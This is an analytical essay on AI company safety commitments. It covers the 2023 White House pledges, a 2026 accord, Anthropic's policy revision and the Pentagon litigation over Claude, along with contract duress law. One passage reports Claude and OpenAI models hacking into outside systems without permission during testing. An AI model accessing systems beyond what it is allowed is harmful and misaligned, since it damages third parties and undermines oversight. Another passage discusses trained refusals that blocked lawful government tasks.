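In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. For each of the 16 companies, they searched for documents the company itself had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company scored one point for each indicator its documents showed it had met. Two team members separately scored all 480 company-indicator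 pairs and agreed on 363 of them, about 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in the second averaged 45.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
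|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Testing by simulated attack (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper gives Palantir a score of zero in one place and 100 per cent in another. The commitment ranks last with either score, and the overall average stays at 53 per cent.

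A score of zero may mean only that a company did not disclose what it had done. The companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, and a firm that protects its model weights well has good reason not to describe how. The low score for weight security in particular is therefore weak evidence of a broken promise.

Other scores are too generous. Many companies got full marks for watermarking because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent, still the best result for any commitment. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum to share information because they belonged to a consortium run by the government's AI Safety Institute, whether or not they shared anything about risks there. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations,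 although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues chose to credit a company's helpful steps even when its other practices worked against them.

The scores also cannot show whether signing changed any company's behaviour. OpenAI, for example, might have scored 83 per cent without signing. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies have a commercial reason to do that anyway. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

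The commitments are hard to enforce because they are vague, and the researchers had to supply much of the standard for judging them. The companies had committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but the text gave no test for whether a team was empowered. Wang and colleagues looked for a named team with adequate resources or the authority to act, and only Google and Inflection passed. An FTC lawyer or a shareholder would face the same problem in court, because it is hard to prove a statement false without an agreed test for it.

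The pledges outlasted the policy around them. President Biden's executive order on AI followed in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office in January 2025. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now lists the order as defunct. No one undid the companies' commitments, which by their own terms run until regulations covering the same issues come into force. A president can cancel a predecessor's order but cannot withdraw a company's promise. The commitments survived mostly because they required so little that a company that had stopped following them gained nothing by renouncing them in public.

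### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The text fills about a page, with a second page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up when they train and deploy their strongest models:

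1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

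The accord creates no new legal requirements. The signatories committed to its measures for now, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn them into law. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The phrase is accurate in a limited sense, since a company that breaks the accord risks embarrassment and the president's anger.

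The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By then SpaceX had replaced xAI in the accord, having taken it over earlier in the year. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

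These dates fix one fault of the 2023 commitments. Anyone can ask a company in January whether it has hired an auditor, and the answer will be yes or no. A false yes would be a false statement of fact to customers and investors, which the FTC or a shareholder could challenge much more easily than a promise to empower a team. However, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the accord lets the companies decide how far their own oversight goes, in Wheeler (2026), *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*. A company could meet every deadline while asking its auditor to examine very little.

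Others see more promise in self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers a voluntary White House document, referred to there as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, in many ways a positive step, though one with open questions. The case for this view is that companies and officials can revise a voluntary standard quickly as they learn which controls work. This is a real advantage in a field that changes every few months, but it also lets them weaken the standard just as quickly.

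### What pressure lay behind the signatures

No published account of the signing describes a threat like the one Hegseth made to Amodei in February, but the companies had reasons to think refusing would be unwise. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public over safety concerns. A company that feared needing official approval for every release might well have preferred a page of voluntary controls.

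By September, however, Trump was resisting calls for new AI safety rules, so the threat of regulation from the White House had weakened. The companies were also under pressure because of their own safety failures, and an accord with the president offered them some protection from criticism. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

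Some signatories also wanted something like the accord anyway. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported two weeks before the signing that Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had both agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Amodei told reporters at the White House that the accord was only "a start", and it is hard to say that someone was coerced into a promise he thinks is too weak.

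Anthropic was still in an unusual position. It was fighting the government in court over the supply-chain-risk designation, and Emil Michael, who had written the Pentagon's case against the company, is a vice chair of the task force that now follows up on the accord. Staying away from the ceremony would clearly have hurt Anthropic, even if nobody said so. However, Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 and are not among the six, which suggests that a large federal supplier could stay out, unless the White House did not ask them to join.

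Whatever its main motive for signing, each company can legally leave the accord without proving that anyone forced it to sign. The motive does help predict who will leave. A company that signed to repair its reputation has less reason to stay once the press stops covering the incidents, whereas one that wanted outside auditors from the beginning may keep them after the White House loses interest.

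### Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic had already shown how a company revokes a pledge. Since 2023, its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that kept the risk acceptable. If the measures were not ready, Anthropic was supposed to stop until they were.

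On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, which separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several of the strictest safeguards moved into the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic committed to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It still promised to delay development, but only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race to build advanced AI and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The old policy had not made that promise depend on Anthropic's position in the race. However, a footnote in its later versions said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection.

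Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also made the argument about falling behind rivals to Time magazine. The company further argued that tests of dangerous abilities often give unclear results, that governments had done less about AI risk than it had hoped, and that a single company could not reach the highest levels of security without outside help. These are serious arguments, and the one about security is hard to dispute, since a private firm has limited defenses against a large state's intelligence service. But Anthropic could have considered them in 2023, when it made the promise, which was valuable because it was meant to bind the company even after it became burdensome to keep.

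Nobody outside Anthropic could have stopped the change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The old policy required the board to approve amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, but it gave customers and the public no say. California's SB 53 also provided little power to enforce the old policy, because Anthropic had published a separate document in December 2025 to comply with that law and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A deception claim would also be weak, because the company publicly announced the change.

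Critics noted that Anthropic published the new policy, which dropped its best-known safety promise, on the day Hegseth met Amodei, threatened the company's business, and gave him until Friday to accept "all lawful uses". To them, it looked as if Anthropic was giving ground where it hoped fewer people would notice. Anthropic said the change had nothing to do with the Pentagon.

The timing is weaker evidence for the critics than it first seems. A long policy that needs board approval takes more than an afternoon to write, so Anthropic must have drafted it before Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had already read an early draft. The new text would also have been an odd way to appease Hegseth, because it gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for. Hegseth and Michael wanted the restrictions on surveillance and autonomous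 weapons removed, but the Responsible Scaling Policy governs when Anthropic trains and releases models, whoever the customer is. Two days later, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand.

A looser connection is still possible. The dispute with the Pentagon had been running since the autumn, so a draft written before the ultimatum could still reflect months of friction with the administration. Anthropic's own explanation partly supports this, because it cites a political climate hostile to AI regulation, which the administration had helped to create. The company's denial could be true of the negotiations with Hegseth even if government policy made the old promise harder to keep.

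The public evidence fits a decision driven by competition better than a concession to the Pentagon, but it consists mostly of the date of the change, its text and Anthropic's own explanation. Dated drafts and board minutes, which Anthropic has no duty to publish, would show when it decided to give up the old commitment and whether anyone mentioned the Pentagon at the time.

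## Checking whether the government may carry out its threat

Outsiders have little legal power over a company that rewrites its own safety policy. The law does more to restrict officials who threaten a company, and the restrictions get stricter the further a threat goes beyond ordinary government purchasing.

Everyone in the Anthropic litigation agrees that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) the Supreme Court held that the government, like a private buyer, can decide whom it deals with and on what terms. Federal contracts also usually let the government end them for its own convenience if it pays for work already done. Hegseth could therefore have insisted on the "all lawful uses" term, ended the agreement when Anthropic refused, and bought from a rival. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the government's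 sanctions on 26 March, but her injunction left the Pentagon free to move to other AI suppliers by lawful means.

For anything harsher, officials need a specific legal power, and they must not use it for a reason that the Constitution forbids.

### Two designation statutes and debarment

Hegseth relied on two statutes when he signed the designation on 3 March. Section 3252 of title 10 dates from 2010 and covers only the Pentagon. Section 4713 of title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives a similar power to the head of any federal agency. The government did not use debarment, which comes from the general purchasing rules.

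| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 | Debarment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product so as to disrupt it, deny its use or spy through it | Fraud, serious breach of contract, or other conduct that casts doubt on the firm's responsibility |
| Procedure | Consultation with officials, a written finding that no milder measure is reasonably available, and an explanation to Congress | The same kind of written finding, after notice to the supplier and a chance to respond; the agency head may postpone the notice in an emergency | Notice and 30 days to respond before the final decision, though new awards stop in the meantime |
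| Reach | National security systems of the Pentagon | The agency's purchases of covered technology, including subcontractors' work | New contracts with every federal agency, and many subcontracts |
| Court | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days | A federal district court |

The two sections differ most in their grounds for action. Section 3252 requires a risk from an adversary, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 4713 does not mention an adversary, and its list of harmful acts ends with a looser verb than section 3252's.

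Neither statute sets an end date for an exclusion, whereas a debarment usually lasts no more than three years. Under the debarment rules, officials must use debarment to protect the government, not to punish. Refusing a new contract term is not a listed cause, so officials who wanted to debar Anthropic would have needed to rely on the catch-all cause concerning a contractor's responsibility. They would also have had to present their reasons to the company before making a final decision.

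### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its usage restrictions. The main compulsory power in the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept orders for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Trump used it in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators. Wilfully disobeying is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

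The president fairly clearly could have ordered Anthropic to keep selling the Pentagon a product it already sold, and to serve the military before its commercial customers. His authority to remove the two restrictions is much less clear. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not provide. Anthropic would have argued that its usage policy was an established term. Government lawyers could have replied that the exception covers terms such as price and payment, and that a supplier cannot defeat a wartime order by writing a condition into its standard policy. The government never issued an order, so no court has ruled on the question.

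An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend. The Act also lets the president allocate services and facilities, but ordering a company to build a different model from the one it sells goes well beyond requiring it to serve one customer first. Anthropic could also have argued that the government was forcing it to write software expressing values it rejects. Courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases, but none has decided how far that protects a trained model.

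The Pentagon may not have needed Claude to be retrained in the short term. It had a working copy on its own systems, and the two disputed restrictions were contractual, so an order would mostly have taken away Anthropic's right to complain. For later models, the Pentagon would have depended on engineers who objected to the work.

### Free speech and the government's leverage

The First Amendment restricts officials even when a statute gives them the power they want to use, and an official can violate it with a threat alone. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of publications it thought unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done about the lists. The Supreme Court held that the commission had set up a system of unlawful censorship,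 even though it could not ban a book or fine anybody.

The Court applied the same idea to business relationships in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, had offered Lloyd's, an insurance market, leniency over unrelated violations if it stopped dealing with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this would be unconstitutional if true. Vullo could criticise the association and try to persuade insurers to leave it, but she could not use her regulatory power to make them punish it for its views. An appeals court held in 2025 that she was still immune from damages, so a company may be unable to collect damages even if an official violated its constitutional rights. Hegseth's order to military contractors to drop Anthropic resembles what Vullo allegedly did, since both involve pressuring a target through businesses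 it relied on.

*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) concerned a benefit rather than a threat. Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV abroad only if they adopted a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the condition because it controlled what the groups said outside the programme the government was funding. The government may still decide what its money buys. On this test, the "all lawful uses" term was probably permissible because it governed what the Pentagon could do with a product it had bought, but a condition that Amodei stop writing about surveillance law would have failed.

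Contractors have the same protection when they criticise the government that hires them. The Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that a Kansas county could not end a rubbish collector's contract for criticising its policies, although courts must weigh the government's interests as a buyer.

Under these cases, officials broke the law if they punished Anthropic for its public arguments about AI in war and surveillance, but the First Amendment gives the company little help if they excluded it for refusing to sign the term. The two courts that heard Anthropic's cases looked at the same weeks in February and March and disagreed about which the officials had done.

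### The California ruling of 27 August

Lin ruled on three government actions: Trump's order to every agency, Hegseth's announcement of 27 February, and the formal designation under section 3252. She decided nearly all the claims for Anthropic without a trial, because the two sides did not dispute the important facts.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for that response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin relied heavily on what the officials had said and written. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk rose as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the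 press". Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon had praised Claude and cleared the company for classified work.

Government lawyers argued that a silent refusal would have led to the same result. Lin found no evidence for this in the private negotiations, which had stayed polite. She asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

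The timing of the ultimatum is the strongest fact against Anthropic. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he made it conditional on a contract term, not on the company's silence. Lin answered that press coverage of the dispute had begun in January, and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk before then. That sequence supports her finding, but it would also fit an official losing patience with a negotiation.

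**Lack of prior process.** The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process protects a company from being publicly branded and barred from competing for government contracts without a chance to answer, even though nobody has a right to such a contract. Lin drew on a decision from nine days earlier, in which the appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and the unclassified evidence before listing it as a "Chinese military company". Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after suing. The main danger described in Michael's memorandum was that Anthropic could switch off a deployed model. If officials had asked, the company could have told them that it had no means of doing so. Lin accepted that a real emergency can justify acting first, but the government had shown none.

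Section 3252's definition concerns an adversary that might sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin read this as aimed at covert acts. Anthropic had argued openly for particular contract terms. In her view, a company does not become an enemy of the country because it raises awkward questions or "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth stated that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one, and he discussed none in his six identical letters to congressional committees. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company he was assessing.

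Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext, written to justify a decision Hegseth had already made. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael dated his memorandum the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the papers that Tuesday. On Wednesday morning, Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

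The email is less damning if the contract restrictions were the risk, because a deal would have removed the danger and Michael had good reason to want one. But government lawyers eventually relied on a different risk, secret tampering with future models. A deal would not have reduced that risk, so it is hard to see why an official who feared it would be pleased to be close to one. Lin said she would have reached the same conclusion without the email.

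The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to their military work. Its lawyers asked Lin to disregard the order, arguing that he could not have meant to do something he had no power to do. She refused. Hegseth had never withdrawn the order, and he could have enforced it quietly by giving future contracts to firms that complied.

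Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority. On a claim about unauthorised sanctions, she ruled for five departments and agencies, including Commerce and NASA, because they had taken only interim steps.

Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a declaration that the actions were unlawful, an order setting aside the designation and Hegseth's announcement, and a permanent injunction. The details were to follow in a separate order. She refused to suspend the injunction for seven days, noting that the government had been under her preliminary order for five months without identifying any harm.

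### The D.C. Circuit ruling of 25 September

Anthropic brought its challenge to the section 4713 exclusion directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, as the statute requires. In April the judges declined to suspend the exclusion while they considered the challenge. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

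In September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Henderson argued that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk, though the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse mistakenly reports that she argued it did.

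The majority began by defining "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, quotes both definitions in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Under these definitions, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates the product's design, and the refusals deny the customer a use of it. Katsas wrote that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", so the developer's reasons are irrelevant.

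The wording supports this reading. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010. It also applied "maliciously" to only one item in the list, introducing an unwanted function, which suggests that the other items do not require malice.

The majority then found enough evidence that Claude posed such a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into its models, and these had repeatedly stopped government users from completing tasks. The argument over Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. Lin had treated similar facts as minor because the refusals in her record came from Anthropic's commercial model and the two disputed military limits were only contractual. Both descriptions can be accurate, since training and contract terms restrict a customer separately. But a refusal that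 comes from training would still occur under an "all lawful uses" agreement, so this evidence does not explain why Anthropic's failure to sign one led to its exclusion.

The majority also held that courts owe officials more deference when a decision involves a judgment about national security. Katsas and Rao had leaned this way at the May hearing, where Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Lin answered that every large AI model is a black box, including those from the suppliers the Pentagon kept.

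Anthropic's due-process claim failed because the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and then given it a fair chance to object. Anthropic asked for reconsideration and received the Pentagon's decision in early June. Section 4713 normally requires notice before an exclusion, so the government needed the emergency exception to give it afterwards. The majority accepted a hearing after the exclusion, which is in tension with the same court's August decision about Hesai, although the statute in this case expressly allows the delay.

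On free speech, the majority agreed with Anthropic that its advocacy was protected and that the exclusion had harmed it, but saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the argument, which rests mostly on chronology. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had given it a contract anyway. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons and surveillance, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when the company finally rejected the term. The majority thought that Hegseth's insults had little bearing on whether his decision was lawful, and that "the nub of this dispute was contractual".

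Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute and did not reach the constitutional claims. She thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, and "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data. The Act's history also supports her reading. Congress passed it in December 2018, after barring agencies from buying products of the Russian security firm Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had itself described the threats it had in mind.

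She also warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor that can enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a certain source of manipulation, not merely a possible one. A software licence that caps the number of users is also a restriction. If the definition ignores motive, it is hard to say why it doesn't cover that licence, and the supplier's only protection is the Pentagon's good judgment about which restrictions are worth acting on.

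### Why both rulings can stand

The two courts applied different statutes, and neither was reviewing the other. Lin could not rule on section 4713, because Congress reserved those cases for the D.C. Circuit. The D.C. Circuit's decisions do not bind a judge in California, where the Ninth Circuit hears appeals. It is consistent to hold that Anthropic is not an "adversary" that might "subvert" a system but is a "person" that might "manipulate" a product.

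The free-speech findings are harder to reconcile, since both courts were explaining the same officials' behaviour. They differ partly because Lin judged a package that included a government-wide ban and an order to private companies, while the D.C. Circuit judged only the removal of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. A contract dispute could plausibly explain the removal, but neither the ban nor the order makes much sense as a way to secure the Pentagon's software. Lin also put the burden on the government to show that it would have acted without the speech, whereas the D.C. Circuit rejected the claim because it saw no causal connection to begin with. Even so, Hegseth signed the section 3252 designation, which Lin found retaliatory, on the same day and for much the same reasons as the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit found was not retaliatory, so one of the courts is probably wrong about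 his motive.

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them. They do not let it use section 3252 against Anthropic or stop contractors from using Claude in unrelated parts of their business. Other agencies may drop Claude for ordinary reasons, but not because Trump ordered them to. An official who wanted to repeat the threat lawfully would cite section 4713, leave other agencies and private customers alone, and say little on social media. A company could still try to cancel a contract by arguing that such a threat was wrongful, because contract law has its own test for wrongful threats.

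### The government's best case

The Pentagon can argue that declining to renew Anthropic's agreement would not have solved its problem, because Claude would have remained in products that other companies supply to the military. Ordinary debarment might not have removed it either. Debarred firms may not take most subcontracts above $45,000, but the rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and a standard Claude subscription could well be one. An exclusion under section 4713, by contrast, applies to subcontractors.

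There is also a good reason to ignore the developer's motive. If a system refuses a lawful order in combat, the officer using it is in the same danger whether the developer is a foreign spy or a conscientious engineer. The argument does not depend on punishing critics. Thayer objects to any supplier's "private veto over lawful operations" but accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, and that judges should review national security claims.

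This is a strong argument for not buying Claude and for telling contractors not to build it into military systems, but a weaker one for what Hegseth did. The Pentagon could have used its contracts to forbid the use of Claude in its work, and the record contains no evidence that anyone considered this. Anthropic's restrictions were also public and had been in the Pentagon's own agreements for two years. A commander can plan around a known limit, which is a large part of the difference between a restriction and sabotage. CCIA similarly complains that the majority's approach treats an openly stated licence term like a hostile act.

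The Pentagon's argument is stronger for limits trained into a model, because neither side can list in advance every request the model will refuse. Lin would have had much less to object to if the government had based its case on that problem from the start, given Anthropic a chance to respond, and limited the exclusion to systems where a refusal could lead to deaths.

### The rehearing petition and the appeals

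On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the majority's rule gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's. Anthropic also warned that American firms now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

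The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant very few such requests, but a split panel and a conflicting decision in California both improve the odds. If a majority of the court's active judges agreed to rehear the case, the court would usually cancel the panel's judgment in the meantime, which would put the legal basis for the exclusion back in doubt.

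In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency suspension. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Lin's final decision has since replaced the preliminary one, so the government would need to appeal the final judgment to overturn the result. Federal rules allow 60 days for that appeal, and it is unclear whether the government has filed one. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about retaliation while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stood, two appeals courts would disagree about the same officials' motives during the same week, and the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to take the case. Until a higher court settles the matter, a company that receives a similar ultimatum can only roughly estimate its chance of winning in court.

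## Testing whether a signed agreement can be cancelled for economic duress

A company that gives in to an ultimatum and signs can later ask a court to cancel the agreement for economic duress. American courts rarely agree, because nearly every business deal involves some pressure and judges want settlements to be final. Courts once released people only from contracts signed in fear of death, injury or imprisonment, but they now accept that a threat to a business can be enough.

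### An improper threat and no reasonable alternative

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow, gives the usual test in section 175. A party can cancel a contract if the other side's improper threat induced it to agree and left it no reasonable alternative.

Section 176 lists the improper threats. Some make a contract voidable even if its terms are fair, including threats to commit a crime or a civil wrong, to have someone prosecuted, to bring a lawsuit in bad faith, or to break the duty of good faith under an existing contract. Other threats count only if the resulting bargain is also unfair. One example is a threat to do something that would hurt the victim without much benefiting the person making the threat. Another is a threatened "use of power for illegitimate ends", which could cover an official who uses a security power to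 win a commercial argument.

A victim who had another way to avoid the threatened harm cannot cancel the agreement. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Duress by Threat* (2016) explains that a buyer whose supplier holds back goods to get a higher price has no claim if it could have bought the same goods elsewhere. Courts are more lenient about inducement, asking only whether the threat led this particular victim to agree, even if a braver person would have ignored it.

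The standard American example is *Austin Instrument v Loral Corp* (1971), decided by New York's highest court. Loral had a $6 million contract to build radar sets for the Navy and bought from Austin 23 of the 40 precision gear parts it needed. In July 1966 Loral was choosing suppliers for a second Navy contract and told Austin it would order only the parts on which Austin was the lowest bidder. Austin demanded higher prices on the first contract, including for parts it had already delivered, and an order for all 40 parts on the second. It then stopped deliveries.

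Loral asked all ten gear makers on its approved supplier list for help. The best offer was to start deliveries in October, too late for radar sets due in September. Loral gave in and wrote to Austin that "we are left with no choice or alternative but to meet your conditions". A year later, three days after the last delivery, it told Austin that it wanted back the roughly $22,250 in price increases.

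The judges sided with Loral by four votes to three. Austin's threat to break its contract was wrongful, but to prove duress Loral also had to show that it could not get the parts elsewhere in time and that suing for breach would not have solved its problem. A lawsuit would have left it without the parts, facing penalties from the Navy and possibly the loss of future orders. The dissenters thought the lower courts had already settled the facts against Loral. They noted that a trade register listed many other suppliers, and that Loral had contacted only those it knew.

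*Totem Marine Tug & Barge, Inc. v. Alyeska Pipeline Service Co* (Alaska Supreme Court, 1978) concerned money instead of goods. Alyeska hired Totem, a new company, to carry pipeline materials from Houston to Alaska. Totem expected to load about 2,000 tons in Houston but found roughly 7,000 tons in badly stacked piles. Loading took 30 days instead of three, and Alyeska ended the contract before the cargo arrived. Totem billed Alyeska between $260,000 and $300,000. An Alyeska official said payment might take a day or six to eight months, while Totem's creditors wanted their money within weeks. Totem accepted $97,500, about a third of what it had billed, and gave up all its claims. It sued less than five months later.

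A lower court dismissed the case without a trial, and the Alaska Supreme Court reversed. It held that Totem could cancel the settlement if Alyeska had deliberately withheld a debt it acknowledged, knowing that Totem faced bankruptcy. Suing was not a real alternative for a company that would have collapsed before a judgment. But the ruling only gave Totem the chance to prove its claims at trial, and the judges called its evidence "somewhat weak". The same court later limited the rule, holding that financial need alone is not enough to cancel a settlement, as the Alaska Bar Association (2003) notes in discussing a similar dispute.

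Loral was already entitled to the gears, and Totem said it was already entitled to its money, so the threats were easy to condemn. A company whose customer asks for new terms at renewal has a weaker duress claim, because the customer does not owe it a renewal.

### The stricter test for federal contracts

A contractor that claims duress by the US government has to meet a stricter test. In *Hartsville Oil Mill v. United States* (1926), officials had threatened to break a contract unless the company accepted a settlement. The Supreme Court held that such a threat is not duress by itself. The company had to show that it faced harm that a lawsuit could not remedy.

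The modern wording of the test for economic duress comes from *Fruhauf Southwest Garment Co. v. United States* (1953), in the Court of Claims, which then heard money claims against the government. A contractor must show that it accepted the other side's terms involuntarily, that circumstances left it no alternative, and that the other side's coercive acts produced those circumstances.

Fruhauf, a Kansas clothing company, had agreed to make 30,000 army overcoats for $18.50 each, after an early reduction. The contract let either side ask to revise the price. In October 1947 army buyers offered $14, based on another manufacturer's costs, or $15 if Fruhauf settled at once. When Fruhauf refused, the contracting officer set the price at $14 and stopped payments. Fruhauf's bank would not lend it more and demanded repayment. The army later raised its figure to $15, and Fruhauf appealed to the Secretary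 of War. On 31 December Fruhauf's president telephoned the bank, accepted $16.67 and dropped the appeal.

The judges accepted that Fruhauf had agreed reluctantly, "perhaps involuntarily", and that its finances left it no other choice, but it still lost. The army's price decisions may have been arbitrary but were not coercive, since officials had twice agreed to reconsider them. Fruhauf could not wait for its appeal because of loans it had chosen to take out. The decision is hard on small firms, because a buyer that stops paying does the most damage to a supplier that depends on credit.

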